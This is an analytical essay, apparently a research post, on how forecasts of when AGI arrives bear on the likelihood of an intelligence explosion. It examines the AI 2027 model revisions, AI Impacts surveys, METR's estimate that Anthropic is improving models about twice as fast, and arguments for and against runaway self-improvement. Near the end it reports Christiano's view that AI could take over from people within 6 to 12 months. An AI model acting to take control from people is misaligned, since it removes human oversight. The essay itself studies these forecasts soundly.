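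A stricter agreement could create a much larger overhang. Suppose it fixed research computation at the amount provided by 20% of the company's initial chips, and the company's total stock doubled every year for five years. Ending the agreement and returning research to 66% of the chips would then raise research computation about 106-fold. An agreement that also limited chip purchases would avoid most of this jump. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible, so its link between early dates and fast takeoffs applies to delays from technical causes and is little evidence about deliberate delays.

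A pause could also end sooner than its designers intend. Participants in the backslashN thread worry that if training an advanced model takes fewer than 10^26 operations, small secret projects will be easier to run and harder to detect, so a pause cannot last as long. A secret project that reached AGI during a pause would have few chips of its own. The overhang would matter only if the project could get other people's chips, or if its method leaked to companies that had chips.

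How a late arrival changes the chance of an intelligence explosion depends on why AGI was late. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone puts the chance at 35% before she knows when AGI will arrive. After a late arrival, she would lower it to 15% if each advance was hard or 20% if chips were scarce, but raise it to 60% if an idea was missing or 40% if development was paused.

| Reason for a late arrival | Chance of an explosion | Probability of this reason if she expects hard advances | Probability of this reason if she expects a missing idea |
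|---|---|---|---|
| Each advance was hard | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| Chips were scarce | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| An idea was missing | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| There was a pause | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance of an explosion | | 29.5% | 43% |

Her estimate falls from 35% to about 30% if she thinks AGI most likely arrived late because the advances were hard, and rises to 43% if she thinks it was most likely because an idea was missing. By then, she could also use the record of earlier progress to judge between these explanations. Slow but steady gains through the 2030s and 2040s, despite plenty of chips, would suggest that each advance had been hard. A long period with little progress, followed by rapid gains from an unfamiliar method, would suggest that an idea had been missing.

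## How forecasts of the date already assume an answer about the explosion

Many forecasters who say AGI will probably come by a date like 2030 reach that date partly by assuming that AI will speed up AI research. People often cite such forecasts as evidence that an intelligence explosion is likely, because an early arrival suggests that AI is easy to improve. They are counting the assumption twice, since it already helped produce the early date.

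### The double count, and a test for it

A forecaster might think there is a 40% chance that AI will speed up research strongly. She gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2032 if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Her overall chance of AGI by 2032 is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46%. A second forecaster agrees with her except that he thinks a strong speed-up is 80% likely, so his overall chance is 62%.

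The second forecaster's 62% is higher than the first's 46% only because he thinks a strong speed-up is more likely. A reader who hears only the 62% might conclude that AGI is near and an explosion therefore more likely, but if she already knows his reasons for expecting a speed-up, his date gives her no further evidence. An actual arrival by 2032 would be evidence, and the first forecaster should then raise her probability of a strong speed-up from 40% to 61% (0.28 / 0.46).

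Rerunning a forecast without the speed-up shows how much of its date comes from this assumption. If the date moves from 2030 to 2045, the early date mostly reflects a belief in the speed-up and can't also be evidence for it. If it moves only to 2031, the date depends on other things, such as the growth in chips, and is better evidence about how hard AGI is to build. In Open Philanthropy's model, removing the speed-up would delay the median by less than a decade.

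### Five years of delay in the *AI 2027* forecast

The AI Futures Project has published enough detail about one of its revisions to apply the test roughly. In April 2025 it released the scenario *AI 2027* and a forecasting model. With median inputs, one version of that model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 replacement put the same milestone in December 2031. The forecasters broke the five-year delay into four parts.

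| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it reaches the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Research needs chips for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about how fast AI learns to do longer tasks | 1 year |

The two years in the first row have two causes. First, the old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast from then on, no matter how many of the easy improvements researchers had already used up. Second, the old model overestimated how much partly developed AI would speed up research. If a superhuman coder would make research nine times as fast, AI halfway to that level made it three times as fast. The new model has a much smaller speed-up at the halfway point, partly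 because the forecasters corrected an error and partly because they chose a more cautious method.

Two years probably understates how much the old date depended on the speed-up, since the new model still includes some help from AI. The year in the second row is also relevant to an explosion, because a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back AI researchers after the superhuman coder arrives as well as before. So about three of the five years came from assumptions that also affect whether self-improvement leads to an explosion.

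Someone who cited January 2027 as a sign of a coming explosion was therefore partly citing a belief that AI would greatly speed up research. Treating the five-year delay as new evidence against an explosion would be the same mistake, because the forecasters had first lowered their estimate of the speed-up, and the later date followed from that. They said their views had changed more because of revisions to the model than because of new evidence about AI.

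Newspapers also made the delay look larger than it was in the forecasters' own estimates. AI Futures Project objects in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several of them compared the old most likely year with a new median. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when a forecaster thinks AGI might take decades. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

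### Revisions that came from observation

Forecasters sometimes change their dates for reasons that don't depend on whether an explosion will happen. Lifland moved his AGI median from about 2060 to about 2050 in July 2022, after AI did much better than he had expected on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Those results are evidence about how hard AGI is, and someone could use them, without circular reasoning, to judge how likely an explosion is.

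The forecasters' next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026), was also mostly of this kind. It brought their dates forward again because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. They had thought the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and now estimated 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to the middle of 2030.

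Even so, a trend like this may already reflect help from AI, because the companies' programmers were using AI to build the newer models. Removing only the future speed-up from such a forecast would leave the present one in, so a complete test also needs an estimate of how much AI is helping now.

The test also gives different results for different milestones, because AI can bring a milestone forward only by helping before it is reached. A date for the Automated Coder depends on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. A date for TED-AI, the milestone closest to AGI, also depends on what happens once AI does nearly all of the research, which is most of what people dispute about an explosion. In January 2026, Lifland's date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than his model's, solely because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

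By April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's at about mid-2029 and Lifland's at about mid-2033. The two were then two years apart on the Automated Coder and four years apart on TED-AI, so about half of their disagreement over when AGI will arrive came from their disagreement about takeoff.

Checking the original scenario against events is another way to separate the two. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, and most of the events they had described were happening on time. But they estimated that AI was speeding up research much less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had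 lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start. If AI products developed nearly on schedule with less help from AI than the scenario assumed, the early part of the scenario probably didn't depend much on that help.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's speed, this would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates most of another year later to allow for slower growth in chips and staff. But the record of 2025 tests only the part of the scenario before AI takes over research. Applying the same 65% rate to the rest assumes that the explosion happens and changes only its timing.

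### A forecast that hardly depends on the speed-up

By contrast, Thomas Kwa presents his simpler model for METR as a forecast of when AI research will be 99% automated, not of what happens after that. Its median date is 2032.

The model does include some feedback, because automation makes research faster. Research output is

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks AI can do, C is the supply of chips, and α and ζ set how much labour and chips matter. As f rises, the same people concentrate on fewer tasks. In January 2026, f was somewhere between 25% and 50% by Kwa's estimate.

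We can apply the test by holding f at its January 2026 value in this formula, so that AI never helps more than it did then. In a rough calculation with every input at the middle of Kwa's range, AI reaches 99% automation in early 2033 if its help grows and in late 2033 if it doesn't. By the time AI can do 99% of the tasks, people can put about 60 times as much work into each remaining one, but this makes research only about 2.4 times as fast, while the growth in chips over the same period makes it more than 40 times as fast.

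So an early date doesn't have to come from a belief in runaway progress. If AI research becomes almost fully automatic in 2032, that would be little evidence of feedback, because Kwa's model predicts nearly the same date with hardly any feedback. The date could still be evidence about an explosion, because in the model it depends heavily on how quickly software improvements get harder to find, which also helps determine whether self-improvement can run away. Automation well before 2032 would suggest that improvements are staying fairly easy to find.

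Kwa also found that other assumptions can matter much more than AI's help. In the AI Futures Project's model, one input sets whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the last. Changing that input alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. People may therefore disagree about the date because they disagree about this input, even if they have the same view of an explosion.

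### A survey in which only the date moved

If people thought that early AGI made an explosion more likely, we might expect their answers about the explosion to change when their forecasts of AGI's arrival do. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about both in several surveys with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers surveys of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

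The surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is close to AGI, though somewhat more demanding. In 2022 the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060, and a year later that date had moved to 2047.

The researchers read a short argument for an intelligence explosion. It starts with AI doing "nearly all research and development", so that better AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years. The researchers then rated how likely the argument was "to be broadly correct", and answered two further questions about progress and AI's abilities at set times after high-level machine intelligence arrives. The table combines the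 dates with the other results listed in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The number of people who answered each explosion question is in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance that the explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
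| Chance of dramatically faster technological progress 2 years later | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| The same, 30 years later | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people in all professions 2 years later | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same, 30 years later | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

The forecast date moved 13 years closer in a single year, from 2060 to 2047, but the median answers about an explosion did not change. The simplest explanation is that most researchers see little connection between when the machines arrive and how likely an explosion is. The explosion questions are about what happens once the machines exist, and someone could easily give the same answer whether the machines arrive in 2047 or 2060.

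The connection might also be too weak to show up in answers to these questions. In Davidson's model, making AGI much easier to build raised the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year by only about 15 percentage points. A change of that size could go unnoticed when a single answer option covers everything from 41% to 60%. It is less likely to go unnoticed in the other questions, where people could give any percentage. But people tend to choose round numbers, which may partly explain why the median was exactly 20% in three surveys.

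Alternatively, researchers may not have really changed their minds about how hard AI is. The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. On average these dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. Small changes of wording also had large effects. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues point out that even 34 years is sooner than the combined forecast of the year before, so the change was probably real. But it may have reflected a general feeling that AI was moving fast more than a new estimate of what remained to be done.

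Researchers may instead have linked the arrival date to the chance of an explosion, but in opposite directions that cancelled out in the medians. An early date might suggest to one person that AI is easy to improve and to another that there will be fewer spare chips. A better test would compare individual answers about the explosion from researchers who expect AGI soon and from those who expect it late. People who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest, so comparing the two groups' answers about the explosion would be a quick first check.

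A later survey would also help, since much has changed since October 2023. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that she had run a fourth survey in 2024 and that results were coming soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Current forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century. Much of that range comes from which milestone the forecaster chooses, and some from how much acceleration the forecaster assumes.

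Leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, some expected AGI within one to four years as of early 2026. It is often unclear how confident they are. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that only some of Anthropic's statements sound like a probability above 50%. Redwood expected it to be clear by mid-2027 that the prediction was wrong, but also expected AI to have made research engineering about twice as fast by then.

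People who regularly forecast AI progress also expect AGI fairly soon. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median respondent to the previous year's survey expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. Respondents who gave earlier dates also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that this correlation wasn't inevitable, because someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI.

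*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the latest dates, given in April and May by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). The institute counted AI as AGI if it could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

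Those years leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An expert who held all the median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and that chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | How much it depends on AI speeding up research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some company leaders, early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | 2027 to 2030 | Unclear from the dates alone |
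| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Heavily, but starting from an estimate of the present speed-up |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Almost entirely |
| AI Futures Project's survey of forecasters | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 | Varies by respondent |
| Kwa's model for METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | By less than a year |
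| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | 2047 or 2050, if this century | Varies by panellist |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | Varies by respondent |

Patel's forecast is the clearest case of an assumed explosion. He expects AI to match every expert by 2030 only because he expects a burst of automated research, so his date can't be a reason to believe in an explosion.

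Forecasters who expect AGI earlier have been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a very hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 got that score on one set of the test's questions soon after the survey closed.

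This is a good reason to give less weight to 2050 but a weaker one to believe in an explosion, because someone who correctly predicts the next 18 months of benchmarks can still be wrong about what AI will do once it takes over research.

### What a joint forecast would have to ask

None of these forecasts gives a probability of an explosion for each possible date of AGI. The closest attempt is a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of research ability first.

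The median expert gave a 20% chance of the acceleration, and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI came to outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the superforecasters moved. The experts reacted more to the condition that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very doubtful. With so few people, one or two changed answers could have shifted any of these medians.

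The pilot can't compare early AGI with late AGI, because its question ends in 2029. If AI first matches human researchers in 2040, any explosion that follows comes too late to count. A forecast that avoided this problem would need at least four questions:

1. When will AI be able to do all AI research, as a probability for each period?
2. If that happens by 2030, between 2031 and 2040, or after 2040, how likely is progress to become at least ten times as fast within the next five years?
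3. When would it happen if AI never sped up research more than it does today?
4. If it happens late, what is the most likely reason?

In the second question, the five years should start when AI takes over research, whatever the year. The speed of progress should still be measured against a fixed period in the past, as in the pilot. Otherwise, if AI had already made research five times as fast before taking it over completely, a further doubling would look like a modest change, even though progress would be ten times as fast as in that past period.

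The third question applies the removal test to each forecaster separately. Two people might both forecast 2030, but without the speed-up, one might move to 2031 and the other to 2050. Averaging their original dates would hide this difference, which matters because only the first person's date could be independent evidence about how hard AGI is to build.

A forecaster can also check her answers to the first two questions against each other. If she gives the three periods probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and puts the chance of an explosion at 55%, 40% and 20% respectively, her overall probability of an explosion should be 36.5%. If she says 60% when asked directly, she has probably counted something twice.

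## What direct measurements add to the arrival date

The arrival date of AGI is indirect evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, so the more directly researchers measure that speed-up, the less information the date adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 30% chance that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion. She thinks AGI will arrive by 2030 with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't, so an arrival by 2030 would raise her estimate to 46%. But in 2026 an evaluator finds that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a result she thought five times as likely if the feedback was strong than if it wasn't. Her estimate immediately rises to 68%. She now expects AGI by 2030 in either case, with probability 0.8 if the feedback is strong and 0.65 if it isn't, so its arrival by then would raise her estimate only to 73%.

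The date would still tell her something, because a measurement made in 2026 can't show whether the speed-up lasted.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, together working the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

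METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects the noise in the data under one method of analysis. METR's estimates using other methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which is probably a better guide to the uncertainty.

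When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the later rise looks steeper than it was and 1.4 is presumably more accurate. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's trend may be the better guide.

The result also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope is also 1.63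 times as steep afterwards.

The difference matters because a jump may happen only once. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos may have jumped ahead because Anthropic trained it with more computation than the trend predicts, and that progress could slow once computation returns to trend. METR's findings count against this being the whole explanation, because the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

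METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. To keep confidential information from other developers, it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its highest-level conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. But even the evaluators thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

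There are still some reasons to trust the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's own estimate was also close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly put its speed-up in August at "not yet" a factor of 2. Its private report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that report.

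Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary leaves out an important restriction, that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's test of real work found a large gap between two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index, so a faster rise in the index may not mean equally fast progress towards AGI.

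### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from effective compute. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all of the extra progress. Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, twice because of more computation and twice because of better algorithms. Eight doublings a year would then require six from algorithms, three times as many as before. If algorithms had provided two thirds of the old progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up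 and AI's share of it.

Next, she assumes that labour and the chips used for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms:

speed of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment chips)

If chips stay on their old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra's last step accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips offset this difficulty and kept progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, but the human workforce grows about as quickly as before, so AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. She thinks the labour uplift may need to be about 10 after several months of faster progress, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

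A tenfold uplift in this sense means that AI helps as much as making every researcher work ten times as fast. That helps more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams have trouble dividing up their work.

The second step is the most sensitive. Thomas Kwa's model for METR raised labour to a power between 0.1 and 0.35, while Cotra uses 0.5. At 0.35, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take about 14 times as much labour, and at 0.1 it would take more than 9,000 times as much. Nobody thinks AI has made Anthropic's staff 9,000 times as productive, so if METR is right about the speed-up and its cause, labour must matter much more than the bottom of Kwa's range implies. That slightly weakens the argument that a shortage of chips will prevent an explosion.

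The other possibility is that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, observes that METR ruled out training computation as the cause but not computation for experiments. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly gave its researchers more chips for experiments, because doing so is worthwhile if AI makes them more productive. He had endorsed METR's findings earlier in the month before changing his mind.

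In Greenblatt's formula, software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and chips to the power 0.45. Software progress would therefore be 2.5 times as fast with a labour uplift of about 5.3, or with an uplift of 3 if Anthropic had twice as many experiment chips as the old trend would have given it. Both uplift figures leave out Cotra's last step. Tadepalli expects extra experiments to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

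This matters for an intelligence explosion because AI labour can grow as the AI improves, whereas a company can shift chips to experiments only until it has none left to shift.

### Asking the researchers

Estimates of labour uplift from other sources differ widely. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 in October, which fits Cotra's calculation well. But the figure comes from informal polls in which employees reacted to a message with an emoji, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

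In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall a randomised trial from the first half of 2025, in which experienced open-source programmers were 20% slower with AI tools but believed AI had made them faster. That result is now out of date. In a follow-up, many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so the researchers couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

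METR (2026) surveyed people in the spring about their use of AI at work. The median respondent reported that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap may arise because people use AI to quickly do many tasks that have little value.

Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic found that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstates their productivity. If coding was half of a researcher's work and AI didn't help with the other half, a formula like Cotra's would convert the eightfold increase into an uplift of about 2.8, the square root of 8. The uplift would be lower if much of the new code was unnecessary.

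A better method is to ask what a company would accept in exchange for its AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as one that leaves a company indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who work four times as fast without it. When Redwood published this in April, it thought an uplift that large was very unlikely, but said that believing in one would radically shorten its timelines.

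Tadepalli applies the same idea to an uplift of 7. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, a company with that uplift should prefer losing 91% of its experiment chips, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. Their median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, these answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

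This is a strong objection to the tenfold figure, though the OpenAI answers understate the full uplift because the question left out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. That model dates from late 2025, when METR's period of faster progress was only beginning, so its help can account for only part of the difference. Anthropic may also have benefited more than OpenAI. My guess is that the true uplift at Anthropic is well above 1.3 and well below 10, in which case extra experiments or other changes contributed more to the faster progress than one would infer from METR's 80%.

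### One observation behind two forecasts

METR's estimate changed both forecasts of the arrival date and expectations of an intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues concluded from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, they had made new forecasts with the AI Futures Project's model. Even the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

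The forecasters' model draws its uncertain inputs at random thousands of times and simulates a different future with each set. The forecasters then kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Each future also includes a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which AI can take over all AI research. In the futures they kept, the median date moved to February 2027.

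The forecasters also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This gave later dates, because most of the futures that had passed the first filter had an even steeper rise between May and November. The other methods they tried were much simpler.

| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
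| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's benefit to research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on what Anthropic or its staff reported in 2026. If those reports are exaggerated, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

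Filtering has its own weakness when so few simulations survive. An observation that a model considered very unlikely may mean that the world is one of the model's rare cases, or that the model is wrong, in which case the surviving simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not reach strong conclusions about it. By August, they had already begun to base their dates partly on how much AI speeds up coding, so the model did not miss the acceleration simply by ignoring AI's help.

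Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in the group and put a 50% chance on the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also put a 35 to 65% chance on TED-AI, the milestone closest to AGI, before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply that they think it quite likely that AI will go from taking over AI research to outperforming top experts at nearly everything within months. So METR's estimate changed both their dates and their expectation of an explosion. Someone who has already raised her probability of an explosion because of METR's estimate would be counting the same evidence twice if she raised it again because the AI Futures Project's dates have come forward.

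METR also has the least evidence about the step from the first milestone to the second. Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI to arrive late often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that automated research will quickly produce AI that is good at everything, because data on other work is hard to collect. The speed of AI research at Anthropic is not evidence against that view.

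Paul Christiano also expects an explosion soon. In interviews and talks in November 2026, which Mowshowitz summarises, he predicted very rapid progress very soon and said AI could take over from people within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

This view is notable because it comes from the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff. If an explosion came in 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as sudden by his 2018 test, because output would not have doubled over the previous four years.

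Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default. He also thinks many who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same acceleration. If he is right, the sudden change in forecasts is partly a late response to old evidence.

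### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second measurement came from OpenAI on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a record of the company's pretraining loss, which is how badly its base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

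Loss is an attractive measure because a computer can calculate it exactly and nobody has to decide which tasks count. Patel relies on it when he argues that AI can check its own progress in pre-training.

Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about the same fraction of the error that training can still remove, so growth at a constant rate lowers loss by less and less. For loss to fall seven times faster along the old curve, effective compute would have to double more than seven times as often. If it had been growing threefold a year, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year (3^7 = 2,187).

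That is hard to believe, so something besides the speed of ordinary improvement has probably changed. OpenAI may have found a method that the old curve does not describe, or much more useful training data. Patel describes a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training. The cause could also be narrower. If AI wrote much of the test code, that code may be easier for newer models to predict, or it may be more similar to their training data.

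The record is good evidence that something in pre-training sped up at a second company, which makes it harder to dismiss METR's finding as a quirk of Anthropic's index. It is much weaker evidence of feedback, because people, AI or extra chips could have produced the fall in loss. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, but this is a prediction.

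### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam's essay of 27 September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is the most detailed case against expecting a runaway soon. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Self-sustaining feedback roughly requires r, the returns to software research, to be at least 1.

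*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the supporting arguments. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

METR's assessment appeared less than six weeks later and responds directly to the last argument. Naam could not have seen the internal models that show the acceleration most clearly. However, dprkay's graph shows that much of the evidence for acceleration still comes from a few data points around Mythos. Smith adds that METR relied on Anthropic's index instead of the public one, and on data that outsiders cannot examine.

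METR's result also weakens the argument from short tasks. If AI has made research progress 1.7 times as fast while it can automate only short tasks, then automating short tasks is enough for a large speed-up. It may not be enough for an explosion, because the long tasks would still limit the pace of research even if the short ones took almost no time.

The argument from rising costs has held up better. Smith cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how well it answers Naam's argument.

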